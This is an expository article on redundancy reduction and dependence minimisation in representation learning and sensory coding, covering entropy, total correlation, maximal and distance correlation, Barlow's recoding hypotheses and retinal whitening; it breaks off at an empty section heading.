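# Redundancy reduction and dependence minimisation in representation learning

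## Background: redundancy, dependence and how they are measured

Representation learning is a branch of machine learning where a training procedure, rather than a human designer, determines how to describe the data. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation. Each position in the list is a feature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, and the encoder might reduce these to 512. Classifiers, search engines and other programs then take those 512 numbers as input.

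Redundancy reduction means training the encoder so that its features do not repeat one another. The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory pathways recode their messages in this way. If two features always rise and fall together, one of them is unnecessary. De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, also list better generalisation to new combinations of familiar properties and features that people can interpret as possible benefits. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, gave a more exact reason for making features independent. To judge whether an event predicts a reward, an animal needs to know how often the event happens anyway. When features are independent, the frequency of any combination can be calculated from the frequencies of the individual features. Storing 20 numbers is then enough for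 20 yes-or-no features, whereas dependent features can require more than a million.

### Entropy, capacity and redundancy

The vocabulary comes from Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) Shannon defined the entropy of a variable whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when N outcomes are equally likely. It is also the shortest average length, in binary digits, that any code for the outcomes can have. The physicist Joseph Atick gives an example in a review of sensory coding, *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (1992). A fictional creature has DNA whose four bases occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so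 the entropy is 1.75 bits per base. Writing every base with two digits uses a quarter of a digit per base more than necessary. Codes of one, two, three and three digits, respectively, reduce the average to 1.75, which saves about 31 megabytes over a billion bases.

The joint entropy H(x, y) is the entropy of a pair of variables taken together. Shannon showed that it never exceeds H(x) + H(y), and that it equals the sum only when x and y are independent. The shortfall is their mutual information:

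I(x; y) = H(x) + H(y) − H(x, y)

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing x reduces the uncertainty about y. It is symmetric in x and y.

Capacity, C, is the most information a representation could carry if it used every combination of values equally often. For d features with N levels each, C is d log₂ N bits. Redundancy is the share of that capacity that the messages leave unused:

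R = 1 − H/C

Shannon estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 50%, counting only structure that spans up to about eight letters. One of his methods was to delete letters from a text and ask someone to restore them. If the reader can restore the text with half its letters missing, the redundancy must be above 50%. Redundancy therefore lets a reader repair a damaged text. Atick warns against removing all of it when there is noise, because redundancy distinguishes signal from noise.

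### Unequal use and total correlation

Write z for a representation with features z₁ to z_d. Adding and subtracting the sum of the single-feature entropies splits the unused capacity exactly in two:

C − H(z) = [C − Σ H(zᵢ)] + [Σ H(zᵢ) − H(z)]

The terms C − Σ H(zᵢ) and Σ H(zᵢ) − H(z) are both non-negative. The first measures how unevenly the individual features use their levels, and it is zero when every feature takes each of its levels equally often. The second is the total correlation, which extends mutual information to any number of variables. It is zero exactly when the features are mutually independent, meaning that their joint distribution equals the product of their individual distributions.

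Atick quantifies the redundancy in written English that comes from unequal letter use and from dependence between letters. An alphabet of 26 letters and a blank has a capacity of about 4.76 bits per letter. Unequal letter frequencies reduce the entropy to 4.03 bits, and dependence between letters reduces it further, to about 1.4 bits by a later estimate of Shannon's. Unequal use thus wastes about 15% of the capacity and dependence about 55%.

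A factorial code keeps the information in the input and has mutually independent components. Such a code does not lower redundancy by itself, as Atick points out; it converts dependence between components into unequal use of their values. For example, two yes-or-no features that always agree, each "yes" half the time, have a capacity of 2 bits, a joint entropy of 1 bit and a total correlation of 1 bit, so redundancy is 50%. If the second feature is replaced with a marker for whether the original two differ, the marker is always "no". Total correlation drops to zero, but redundancy is still 50% because the marker never takes one of its two values. Redundancy falls only when the marker is discarded.

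That order of work probably explains why later methods aim mostly at total correlation. Dependence tends to be the larger part of redundancy, and once it is gone, a designer can repair unequal use one feature at a time. Another reason is that neural networks have real-valued features, which have no definite capacity until someone limits their range and precision. Total correlation needs no such limit, and it stays the same under any invertible change to a single feature, such as a change of units. Decorrelation losses penalise only part of it, the linear correlation between pairs of features. In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (1992), Schmidhuber had already tried to remove nonlinear dependence as well.

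### The Gaussian case

Total correlation is hard to compute in general, because it requires the joint distribution of all the features. For jointly Gaussian features there is a short formula. A Gaussian feature with variance σ² has entropy ½ log₂(2πeσ²), and d of them with covariance matrix K have joint entropy ½ log₂((2πe)ᵈ det K). In the difference the constants cancel, and dividing out the variances turns the covariance matrix into the correlation matrix Q:

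total correlation = −½ log₂ det Q

For two features with correlation ρ, det Q is 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.21 shared bits, 0.8 to 0.74 bits and 0.99 to 2.8 bits, and the figure grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Uncorrelated Gaussian features have det Q = 1 and a total correlation of zero, so decorrelation is enough to make Gaussian features independent.

Some current methods rely on the assumption that the representation is Gaussian. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization*, compress recordings such as electrocardiograms into a fixed number of vectors. Their training objective includes a negative log-determinant, which, for vectors of fixed length, is lowest when the vectors are orthogonal. They prove that minimising this term minimises total correlation if the representation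 is Gaussian. However, neither this term nor their reconstruction loss makes the representation Gaussian, and for other distributions the term can reach its minimum while a great deal of dependence remains.

### Uncorrelated, mean-independent, independent

Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let y = x². Then x determines y completely, but their Pearson correlation is zero because y falls on the left half of the range exactly as it rises on the right. The Gaussian formula gives zero bits of mutual information for this pair, but the true value is infinite. Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, gives the less obvious example of 5x³ − 3x, which is also uncorrelated with x on the same interval.

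A natural fix is to predict y from x with any function, not just a straight line. The best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean of y given x. If no function of x beats a constant prediction, y is mean-independent of x. Mean independence is stronger than zero correlation but weaker than independence. In an example from De Plaen and colleagues, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation x. The best prediction of y is 0 for every x, but y still depends on x because its standard deviation doubles as x goes from 1 to 2.

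De Plaen and colleagues offer this as a case that defeats methods based on predicting features from one another, but it defeats them in only one direction. A value of y far from zero makes a large x more likely, so y helps predict x. Rényi's example of a point that falls anywhere in a disc with equal probability defeats prediction in both directions. Given either coordinate, the other averages zero, yet the two are dependent because a point near the left or right edge has little vertical room. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024), in *Distance Covariance, Independence, and Pairwise Differences*, add a case that more closely resembles ordinary data, the standard bivariate t-distribution. Its density looks much like a round Gaussian cloud, and the mean of y given x is always zero, but the variance of y grows with x².

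Three or more features can be dependent even when every pair is independent. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let x₃ be their sum modulo 1, which keeps only the fractional part. If x₁ is 0.3, x₃ is still uniform between 0 and 1, because x₂ is. The same holds for every other pair. But any two of the variables determine the third, so the three are not mutually independent. In the yes-or-no version, the third variable is "yes" exactly when the other two differ. The *total correlation* page in the documentation of dit, a software library for information theory, lists the total correlation of this example as 1 bit for all three variables and 0 for a pair. No measure that compares features two at a time can detect this dependence, however sensitive it is to nonlinear relations.

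### Maximal correlation

The maximal correlation of x and y is the largest Pearson correlation attainable after transforming each of them:

mCor(x, y) = sup Cor(f(x), g(y))

The supremum is taken over all functions f and g whose values have finite, positive variance. For x and x², the maximal correlation is 1, since squaring x makes the two identical. For the disc it is 1/3, attained by the transformations x² and −y², and for a normal pair it is the absolute value of ρ. Maximal correlation satisfies all seven postulates that Rényi proposed for a measure of dependence, including that it should be zero only when the variables are independent and that one-to-one transformations of either variable should not change it.

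The definition also lets us order the kinds of independence. De Plaen and colleagues classify training methods by the transformations each method allows on each side of the correlation. The table below follows that scheme and adds the pairwise case.

| Applied to one feature | Applied to the other features | What zero correlation then means | Dependent case that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear function | linear function of one of them | uncorrelated | x and x² |
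| linear function | any function of all of them | mean-independent | point in a disc |
| any function | any function of one of them | pairwise independent | x₁, x₂ and their sum modulo 1 |
| any function | any function of all of them | mutually independent | none |

Neither mean independence nor pairwise independence implies the other. The variables in the disc example are mean independent but not pairwise independent, and the reverse is true for the sum modulo 1.

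Rényi conceded that maximal correlation is often difficult to calculate, and showed that the best pair of transformations sometimes does not exist. In a finite sample where no value repeats, some pair of functions makes the points perfectly correlated, so the unrestricted estimate is always 1, even for independent data. In *Four simple axioms of dependence measures*, Móri and Székely prove a general result behind this problem. A measure that covers all bounded, non-constant variables and is unchanged by every one-to-one transformation cannot be continuous, so two almost identical distributions can receive very different values. They therefore consider maximal correlation problematic to apply. In practice, researchers restrict f and g to a manageable family, such as small neural networks in adversarial training. A low value then means only that they found no dependence using that family, and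 the variables may still be dependent.

### Distance correlation

*Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) measures dependence without searching over functions. The method starts from n paired observations of x and y.

1. Compute the distance between every two x values, giving an n-by-n table. Do the same for y.
2. From each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and add the mean of the whole table. Call the results A and B.
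3. Average the products of matching entries of A and B. This is the squared distance covariance of x and y.
4. Divide by the geometric mean of the same quantity computed for x with itself and for y with itself, and take the square root.

The result lies between 0 and 1. As the sample grows, it converges to a value that is zero if and only if x and y are independent, provided both have finite means. The centring in the second step is essential. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw give a four-point distribution in which the raw distances have a covariance of exactly zero although the variables are dependent, and centring reveals the dependence. Since x and y may be vectors of different lengths, a researcher can also test one feature against all the others at once, which detects the dependence in the sum modulo 1 example.

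Distance correlation can be well below 1 even when one variable completely determines the other. For x uniform between −1 and 1 and y = x², Raymaekers and Rousseeuw report a value of about 0.24. They leave out the final square root, and with it the value is 0.49. Machine-learning papers use both conventions, so a reader has to check which one a table follows. In a sample, the value reaches 1 only when one set of points is a shifted, rescaled and rotated copy of the other, and for a normal pair it never exceeds the absolute correlation. The sample value cannot be negative, so independent data usually produce a value slightly above zero. The standard check is to shuffle the y values many times, which destroys any relation with x, and see whether the original value stands out from the shuffled ones.

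Distance correlation satisfies all four axioms that Móri and Székely propose for dependence measures, including continuity. They prove that a measure with this continuity property cannot be invariant under every one-to-one transformation. Shifting or rescaling a feature leaves the distance correlation unchanged, but applying a nonlinear function to the feature can change the value, even when the function loses no information.

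### Keeping the information

Any workable method for reducing dependence also needs a term that preserves information or serves a task, because an encoder can minimise dependence without representing its input. For example, an encoder could ignore its input and return 512 independent random numbers. Their total correlation would be zero, and so would the mutual information between input and representation. The same is true of an encoder that always returns the same constants, because a constant is independent of everything.

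Atick wrote such an objective for sensory coding. Let L stand for the input activities and O for the recoded outputs. The recoding should minimise

Σ H(Oᵢ) − μ [H(O) − H(L)]

where the weight μ sets the price of lost information. Without the bracket, the cheapest code is a constant one. If μ holds H(O) equal to H(L), the joint entropy cannot move, and lowering the sum of the single entropies is then the same as lowering total correlation. Li and colleagues have nearly the same trade-off in modern form. They maximise the mutual information between signal and representation minus λ times the total correlation, and enforce the first term by making a decoder rebuild the signal from the representation alone. De Plaen and colleagues state the general version: minimise a task loss subject to the features being independent. Because they cannot solve the constrained problem directly, they minimise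 the task loss plus λ times a dependence penalty. The task can be to reconstruct the input, to classify it, or to give two altered views of one image the same representation.

With a finite λ, some dependence will usually remain wherever removing it would raise the task loss by more than it lowers the weighted penalty. Which information the representation keeps also depends on the task. A reconstruction loss favours information whose absence would add most to the error, while a classification loss requires only the information that separates the classes.

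Features can be fully independent and lose no information without it being determined what each one represents. De Plaen and colleagues note that an integer from 1 to 16 can be encoded in one feature or in four binary features. If all 16 values are equally likely, the four binary features are independent and together preserve the number, but no single one of them represents it.

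## Barlow's argument for recoding sensory messages, and his later revision

Barlow came to redundancy by asking why the retina transforms the signals from its light receptors. In cats, this transformation is complicated and changes as the eye adapts to the level of light. He thought physiologists could make sense of it only if they knew what it was for. Barlow's *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961) compares physiologists who lack this knowledge to someone studying a wing without knowing that birds fly.

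The idea was older than the chapter, and Barlow named several predecessors. In the late nineteenth century, Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson had described scientific laws as a means to "economy of thought". The psychologist Fred Attneave had applied Shannon's theory to vision in 1954. Barlow's own *Sensory mechanisms, the reduction of redundancy, and intelligence* (1959) had described a simple procedure, devised with P. E. K. Donaldson, for finding the best code for two nerve fibres.

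### Attneave's guessing game

Shannon had measured the redundancy of English by asking people to guess missing letters. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, did the same with a picture. The picture showed a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall, in 50 rows of 80 cells. Each subject went through the 4,000 cells in order and guessed the colour of each until the guess was right. The six subjects made between 13 and 26 errors, while random guessing would produce about 4,000. Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, which is a redundancy of 97.5 to 99.5%.

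The errors fell mostly at the edges of objects, and especially at corners. Subjects could easily predict the next cell inside a patch of uniform colour, and they could easily predict the right side of the bottle once they noticed that it was symmetrical. In a separate experiment, 80 people copied outline shapes using only ten dots for each shape, and put most of the dots where the outline bent most sharply. Attneave thought it likely that a major function of perception is to describe the scene more economically than the receptors do.

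Attneave's economical descriptions could lose a great deal of information. He made a pattern of 19,600 cells, each black or white at random. The pattern has no redundancy, but people see it as an even texture. If it were the upholstery of a sofa, he argued, an engineer transmitting the picture could send the instruction "fill in at random" and lose all 19,600 bits without the viewer minding. Barlow's redundancy reduction was stricter, because it required the code to be reversible, so that the input could be reconstructed exactly from the output. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) complained that people often confuse this with selective coding, which discards information permanently.

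### Three hypotheses about sensory relays

Barlow uses the term "sensory relay" loosely to mean any place where nerve cells receive sensory messages and pass them on, up to the highest levels of the brain. In his 1961 chapter, he offers three hypotheses about what these relays do.

- They detect "passwords", meaning stimuli with a special significance for the animal. A frog snaps at small moving objects, so some cells in its visual system may serve to pick out things worth snapping at.
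- They are filters, which other parts of the nervous system adjust to suit their current needs.
- They recode messages so as to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information.

A relay could detect passwords, filter messages and recode them. But the first two discard most of the incoming information, while recoding preserves it. Barlow compared recoding to a newspaper that does not report last night's sunset. Its readers still know that the sun set, because they know the paper leaves out routine events.

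Barlow apologised for not discussing the experimental evidence and called the hypotheses "orientating ideas". He proposed judging them by whether they made sense of known facts and led to fruitful experiments.

### Capacity when impulses are scarce

To state the redundancy hypothesis exactly, Barlow treated a nerve pathway as a noiseless channel with binary signals. In each short interval of time a fibre carries either one impulse or none. There are F fibres and R intervals per second, and each fibre carries I impulses per second on average. A fibre therefore fires in a fraction I/R of its intervals. The capacity of the pathway is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability, multiplied by the number of fibres and intervals:

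C = −FR [(I/R) log₂(I/R) + (1 − I/R) log₂(1 − I/R)]

A fibre that fires in half of its intervals can carry 1 bit per interval, the maximum, while one that fires in a tenth of them can carry 0.47 bits.

In Barlow's model the relay can vary only I. Since I is normally below R/2, using fewer impulses lowers the capacity. If the output still carries all the information in the input, that information fills a larger share of the capacity, so redundancy falls. The hypothesis is therefore that the relay uses whichever available code needs the fewest impulses on average. Such a code gives common inputs outputs with few impulses, though a rare input may get an output with more impulses than the input had.

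Barlow conceded that the assumptions were too simple and possibly quite wrong. There was already evidence that the number of impulses over a longer period matters, rather than the presence of a single impulse in a short interval. In that case, a fibre's capacity is much lower than the formula gives. He overestimated it on purpose, because physiologists could easily add any inefficiency they later found to the theory, but a theory that had underestimated the nervous system might collapse.

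### Recoding two fibres

Suppose that fibres A and B enter a relay and fibres X and Y leave it. There are four possible inputs and four possible outputs in any interval, so there are 24 ways to match them one to one, all of them reversible. Two of these codes use the fewest impulses on average. Both assign the most common input to silence and the rarest to the output where X and Y both fire, and they differ only in which output fibre is called X.

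Barlow worked through a case where inputs A and B both fire fairly rarely, and B hardly ever fires without A. He gave no probabilities, so the ones below are illustrative.

| Input | Probability | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.80 | 0 | neither | 0 |
| A alone | 0.10 | 1 | X alone | 1 |
| A and B | 0.09 | 2 | Y alone | 1 |
| B alone | 0.01 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |
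| average per interval | | 0.29 | | 0.21 |

The recoding loses no information, because Y fires exactly when B does, and A fires exactly when only one of X and Y does. The joint entropy is 0.97 bits both before and after recoding. The saving in impulses comes from the third and fourth rows, where a fairly common input now takes one impulse instead of two, and a very rare one takes two instead of one.

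Barlow gave the example of an output, X, that signals a relation between two inputs, A and B, rather than any single input. X fires when A and B differ. A physiologist who recorded from X while stimulating the inputs one at a time would find that it responds to A and to B, but would miss that it is silent when they fire together.

The recoding also removes almost all of the dependence between the two fibres, reducing their mutual information from 0.20 bits to less than 0.0001 bits. Two yes-or-no signals are independent exactly when P(neither) × P(both) equals P(only the first) × P(only the second). These products are far apart for A and B (0.072 and 0.001) but nearly equal for X and Y (0.008 and 0.009).

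That near-equality depends on the probabilities. If the most common input had probability 0.7 and the other three had 0.1 each, the products would be 0.07 and 0.01 under the most economical code, and none of the other 23 codes would bring them closer together. About 0.09 bits of dependence would remain.

Whether redundancy falls in the example depends on the definition of capacity. By Barlow's formula, capacity drops from 1.19 to 0.97 bits per interval, and redundancy drops from 19% to about 0.05%. Against a fixed capacity of 2 bits, one for each fibre, redundancy is 51.6% before and after. Barlow defines capacity as the most information the pathway could carry at its present average firing rate, so he does not count a quiet fibre as waste. His measure of redundancy includes dependence between fibres, plus a small loss when some fibres fire more often than others. In the input, dependence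 accounts for 0.20 of the 0.23 wasted bits.

Trying every code is feasible only for tiny inputs. Three binary fibres allow 40,320 reversible codes, and four allow about 21 trillion. Barlow assumed that genes, chance and the difficulty of building certain codes would narrow the choice. He also suggested that relays work in stages, first recoding small groups of neighbouring fibres and then combining the results. This scheme can miss dependence that involves more fibres than one group contains. For example, a relay that handles only pairs would miss the dependence among three fibres if every pair were independent.

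Barlow drew three predictions from the hypothesis:

1. Usual stimuli should evoke fewer impulses.
2. The transformation at a relay should change when the probabilities of the stimuli change.
3. Output fibres may respond to rather complex features of the input, as X does.

Barlow did not say how quickly the code should adapt when the stimuli change, and he warned that the idea needed many more details before it became a working hypothesis.

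### From saving impulses to independent units

Barlow thought recoding would help an animal learn as well as being economical. An animal that has just received a reward must find out which of its sensory messages predicted it, and with millions of fibres it cannot examine every possible message. After recoding, the number of impulses in a message shows roughly how rare the message is. A rat that runs a maze once a day could then limit its search to patterns that occur about once a day. The help is crude, because the code is based only on the order of the frequencies. From the code, the animal could tell that B without A is the rarest input, but not whether it happens once an hour or never.

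By 1989, Barlow's emphasis had moved from economy to knowledge. In *Unsupervised Learning*, he argued that the redundancy of sensory messages supplies an animal's internal model of "what usually happens", against which it can compare new messages and notice anything unexpected. Means, variances and covariances provide some of this knowledge, and Barlow suggested that a method called minimum entropy coding might provide more.

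A minimum entropy code is a reversible code that minimises the sum of its individual units' entropies. Because reversibility fixes the joint entropy, such a code also minimises total correlation. In the two-fibre example, the joint entropy stays at 0.969 bits while the sum falls from 1.170 to just under 0.969 bits.

With two output fibres, the code with the fewest impulses also has the smallest sum of entropies. Adding a third fibre can reduce the number of impulses but increase the sum of entropies. Suppose one fibre fires for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. No input then needs more than one impulse, and the average falls from 0.21 to 0.20. But the sum of entropies rises to 0.986 bits, so total correlation is 0.017 bits, about 200 times its value with two fibres. The three fibres are dependent because no two of them ever fire together.

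Barlow and colleagues took independence as the goal in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, and showed how to find the code when the probabilities of the inputs form a geometric progression. The code for each input is its rank written in binary, counting up from 0 for the most common input. If every input is r times as probable as the one before, input 5 has a probability proportional to r⁵. In binary, 5 is 101, and r⁵ is r⁴ × r, with one factor for each digit that is 1. Every other number factors in the same way, so the digits are independent when the inputs fill all the binary numbers of a given length. The probabilities of keyboard characters in ordinary text come close to a geometric progression. For these characters, the paper also approximates a minimum entropy code by starting from the standard 7-bit code and repeatedly recoding the bits in pairs, triples and larger groups.

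They also proved that enlarging the output channel can lower the sum of the fibres' individual entropies. For four inputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this sum is 1.44 bits with any code on two fibres, but 1.41 bits with three fibres, one for each of the rarer inputs. Here the extra fibre reduces dependence, whereas it increased dependence in the earlier example.

The account of how recoding helps learning also became more exact. Suppose that food arrives at random moments, unrelated to A and B. Both fibres will be firing at 9% of those moments, the same as at any other time. But an animal that knows only how often each fibre fires would multiply the two rates and expect them to fire together 1.9% of the time, so it would wrongly conclude that the pair predicts food. After recoding, the same event is "Y without X", and the same multiplication gives 8.9%, which is close enough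 to 9% that the animal would not make this mistake.

Barlow wrote in 1989 that independent units make it possible to form associations with logical functions of the units as well as with the units themselves. In a 1997 Cambridge doctoral thesis on neural networks that keep information while lowering the sum of output entropies, Harpur described fully independent representations as extremely hard to achieve in most real situations, but argued that any reduction in redundancy can bring similar benefits.

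### Why compression makes counting harder

In 2001 Barlow withdrew a large part of his argument. He now thought that he and Attneave had been wrong to emphasise compression and economy in the number of neurons.

Barlow revised his view partly because the visual cortex has vastly more neurons than the optic nerves have fibres. He had known about this difference in 1961, and his model allowed the number of fibres to grow as long as each fired rarely enough. But by 2001, recordings from animals without anaesthetic had raised the estimates of firing rates, and he saw no convincing evidence for the huge reserve of nearly silent neurons that his model required. If capacity increases from the eye to the cortex but information cannot, then redundancy must increase too.

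His other reason was that compressed codes are bad for counting. Independence helps an animal work out how often two events would coincide by chance, as in the food example. But the animal must still count how often they actually coincide, which requires a place in the brain that registers those occurrences and no others.

A compressed code usually provides no such place. It represents many inputs with few units by making about half of the units active at any time. If each input activates ten of 20 units, two inputs picked at random share five active units on average. If every unit keeps a tally of its own activity, each occurrence of one input also raises about half of the tallies for another. The animal can subtract the average effect of this interference but not the random variation around it, so its estimates are less reliable and it needs more data to learn the same thing.

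Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001), in *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*, calculated the size of the loss. They defined efficiency as the smallest possible variance of a frequency estimate divided by its actual variance, so an animal needs roughly twice as much data at 50% efficiency as at full efficiency. In one of their two models of neural learning, a network can count fewer events at 50% efficiency than it has cells. In the other, the number of events it can count at that efficiency is between a tenth and a quarter of its number of synapses, the connections between cells.

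According to Barlow, the simpler model requires log₂ R binary units to give each of R inputs a different pattern, but about R units to estimate reliably how often each input occurs. For a million inputs, that means 20 units to distinguish them and about a million to estimate their frequencies. Modifiable connections between the units reduce the number needed for estimating frequencies, but it remains far greater than log₂ R.

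In *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting*, Barlow and Gardner-Medwin (2000) argued that events that matter to an animal's behaviour are easiest to count when each has its own unit. Such a code is less flexible than one that spreads each event over many cells, which can also detect and count events that nobody foresaw. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow found that to count rare but important events efficiently, a network needs more active cells for them than for common events. Barlow's 1961 code also gave rare inputs more impulses, though for a different reason.

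This result makes the three-fibre code look better, because that code gives each active input its own fibre, so a tally on that fibre is an exact count. But it also has more dependence. More generally, Barlow noticed that negative correlations between units reduce overlap and make counting more efficient, but also increase redundancy. He took this as a reason to doubt that Shannon's redundancy is the right measure for the brain, and suggested that reducing overlap might be a better aim.

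### Making hidden redundancy explicit

Barlow still believed that statistical structure in sensory messages is important. He thought animals should find and use this structure, and that whether to remove it depends on the purpose. Animals need this structure to predict where prey will go, pick out a familiar call from noise and learn what leads to food.

Barlow called redundancy from unequal use "manifest", because anyone who watches one unit for long enough can discover it. He called redundancy from dependence between units "hidden". Hidden redundancy can be very hard to find, and ignoring it leads the animal into serious errors. His new aim was to convert hidden redundancy into manifest redundancy.

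The two-fibre code turns dependence into unequal use. As a share of the fixed 2-bit capacity, unequal use rises from 41.5% in the input to 51.6% in the output, while dependence falls from 10.1% to almost nothing. In 1961 Barlow presented economy of impulses as a way to reduce redundancy. Forty years later he thought it might be better to describe it as putting redundancy into a standard form, which is visible wherever a neuron's activity is visible. If all the redundancy took this form, the code would be factorial. He expected this to be exceedingly difficult to achieve with the many units in a sensory system, and possible only in stages, which might explain why the brain uses so many neurons.

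Barlow still wanted independent units, or at least units whose dependences are easy to find, but he no longer wanted few of them. He favoured a sparse code, in which only a small share of a large population is active at once. In 1961 he had considered an extreme version, in which a single active cell out of a million represents everything an animal currently perceives. He later settled on a relatively small number of active "cardinal cells", each signalling something specific enough that its activity conveys more than one bit.

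### How far a design argument reaches

Barlow's case is a design argument. He starts from a task and its constraints and works out what a good solution would look like. His conclusions can be certain, but only given that task and those constraints. If a relay has two noiseless binary fibres on each side, the input probabilities are those in the table, and the only aim is to minimise impulses, then no reversible code uses fewer impulses on average than the one shown. The calculation doesn't establish that real relays face that problem or that evolution found the solution.

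The best way to recode sensory messages depends on the task. Barlow considered these messages highly redundant in both 1961 and 2001, but a few highly active units seemed ideal for transmitting them, while counting them required a great many mostly inactive units. Other tasks give different answers. *Principles of perceptual representation*, a textbook chapter on computational neuroscience, treats efficiency, sparsity and prediction as separate principles, each with its own optimisation problem, and notes fundamental tensions among them. Barlow's argument covers only a few of the possible uses of independent features, so it does not establish that they are good in general.

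Experiments can test Barlow's predictions, but some would hold even if he were wrong. Password detectors would also respond to complex features. Impulses use a lot of the brain's energy, and Barlow acknowledged in 2001 that this is a reason to use fewer of them whether or not doing so exposes redundancy. A more distinctive prediction is that a relay changes its transformation when the probabilities of its stimuli change. A redundancy-reducing relay should change with the statistics of its input even when the animal's needs stay the same, whereas a filter controlled by other brain areas would change with those needs.

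## Recordings from nervous systems and statistics of natural images

Researchers have tested redundancy reduction in two main ways, which Simoncelli (2003) reviews in *Vision and the statistics of the visual environment*. One is to record from nerve cells while an animal receives natural stimuli and measure how much the responses depend on one another. The other is to calculate an efficient code from the statistics of natural images and compare it with the cells that physiologists have found.

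Natural images are highly redundant. Barlow cites Daniel Kersten's estimate of 50 to 75%, which came from an experiment in which people filled in missing pixels. He suspected the true figure was higher, because image compression can reach ratios of 10 to 1 or more. Attneave's guessing game had given an estimate of at least 97.5%, but for a single, very simple picture.

### Contrast and prediction in the fly's eye

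Large monopolar cells sit behind the photoreceptors of a blowfly's eye and respond to contrast, which is how far the brightness at a point differs from that of its surroundings. Each cell has a small number of distinguishable response levels and wastes capacity if it uses some more often than others. Atick describes how Simon Laughlin checked for this waste in 1981. Laughlin measured how often each contrast occurs in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. To use all its levels equally often, a cell must respond to each contrast in proportion to the share of natural contrasts below it, so a contrast higher than 70% of the others should produce 70% of the maximum response.

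The cells' responses to sudden brightening and dimming followed this curve closely. As *Principles of perceptual representation* points out, the curve comes entirely from the images, so Laughlin had no free parameters to adjust. This is strong evidence about unequal use of response levels within one cell, but not about dependence between cells.

Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982) addressed dependence with a theory of predictive coding. The retina's output cells, the ganglion cells, send their fibres to the brain through the optic nerve. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it. In many ganglion cells it has a centre and a surround that act in opposite directions, so that light in the centre excites the cell, for example, and light around it inhibits the cell. On this theory, the surround predicts the brightness at the centre, and the cell transmits only the error:

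x = s − Σ wₙsₙ

Here s is the signal at the centre, sₙ are the signals of nearby receptors, and wₙ are the weights that give the best prediction. Suppose there is one neighbour, whose signal has the same variance as the centre's and a correlation of 0.9 with it. Subtracting 0.9 times the neighbour's signal leaves 19% of the original variance. The cell can then use its whole range of responses for this smaller signal. In dim light single receptors are less reliable, so the theory predicts a weaker and broader surround. Srinivasan and colleagues reported this change in the fly.

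### Whitening, and why noise limits it

Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, asked what filter would remove the correlations from a whole image. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, some coarse and some fine. The power spectrum gives their strength at each spatial frequency f, the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. In natural images power falls roughly as 1/f², so stripes twice as fine have a quarter of the power. The coarse patterns dominate because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. If the points were uncorrelated and equally variable, the spectrum would be flat, or "white".

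A filter that multiplies the amplitude of each pattern by K(f) multiplies its power by K(f)². The output power is then K(f)²/f², which is the same at every frequency if K(f) is proportional to f. Whitening therefore weakens an image's coarse patterns relative to its fine ones. A receptive field with an opposing surround does this, because a broad patch of light both excites the cell through the centre and inhibits it through the surround.

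Noise from the random arrival of photons has a roughly flat spectrum, and a whitening filter amplifies it at high frequencies. Suppose the image has power 100/f² and the noise has power 1. After whitening, the image has power 100 at every frequency, while the noise has power f². At f = 1 the noise is a hundredth of the signal, at f = 10 they are equal, and at f = 30 the noise is nine times stronger. The best filter therefore rises with frequency as long as the signal dominates, and then falls to suppress the finer patterns, where noise dominates.

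The turning point depends on the light level. Signal power grows with the square of the light level but photon noise only in proportion to it, so the frequency at which they are equal grows with the square root of the light level. In light 100 times dimmer, that frequency is ten times lower. In very dim light, the filter's gain should fall with frequency over almost its whole range, so it smooths the image by averaging neighbouring points. Redundancy is then useful, because averaging noisy copies of a signal makes it more reliable.

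Atick compared these predictions with published measurements. In bright light, the sensitivity of cat and monkey cells rises with frequency and then falls. In dim light, the rise disappears. The monkey filters flatten a 1/f² spectrum at low frequencies in bright light. The predicted curves also fit human contrast sensitivity over a wide range of light levels, and the constants Atick chose stay the same at every level. But human sensitivity depends on the brain as well as the retina, and Atick expected only qualitative agreement with single cells.

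Red- and green-sensitive receptors respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so their signals are correlated. If both signals have variance 1 and their correlation is r, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, with variances in the ratio 1 + r to 1 − r. The two receptor types' peak sensitivities are about 30 nanometres apart in macaques and about 90 in goldfish. The signals are therefore more correlated in macaques, which makes their difference weaker and more exposed to noise, so an efficient retina should smooth it more. Atick used this to explain why most colour-sensitive cells in primates compare one receptor type in the centre with another in the surround, whereas some goldfish cells compare both types at every point.

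This theory concerns linear filters, which can remove only pairwise correlations. Atick assumed Gaussian signals, but natural images are not Gaussian, so a perfectly white output could still contain a lot of dependence.

### Movies shown to cats

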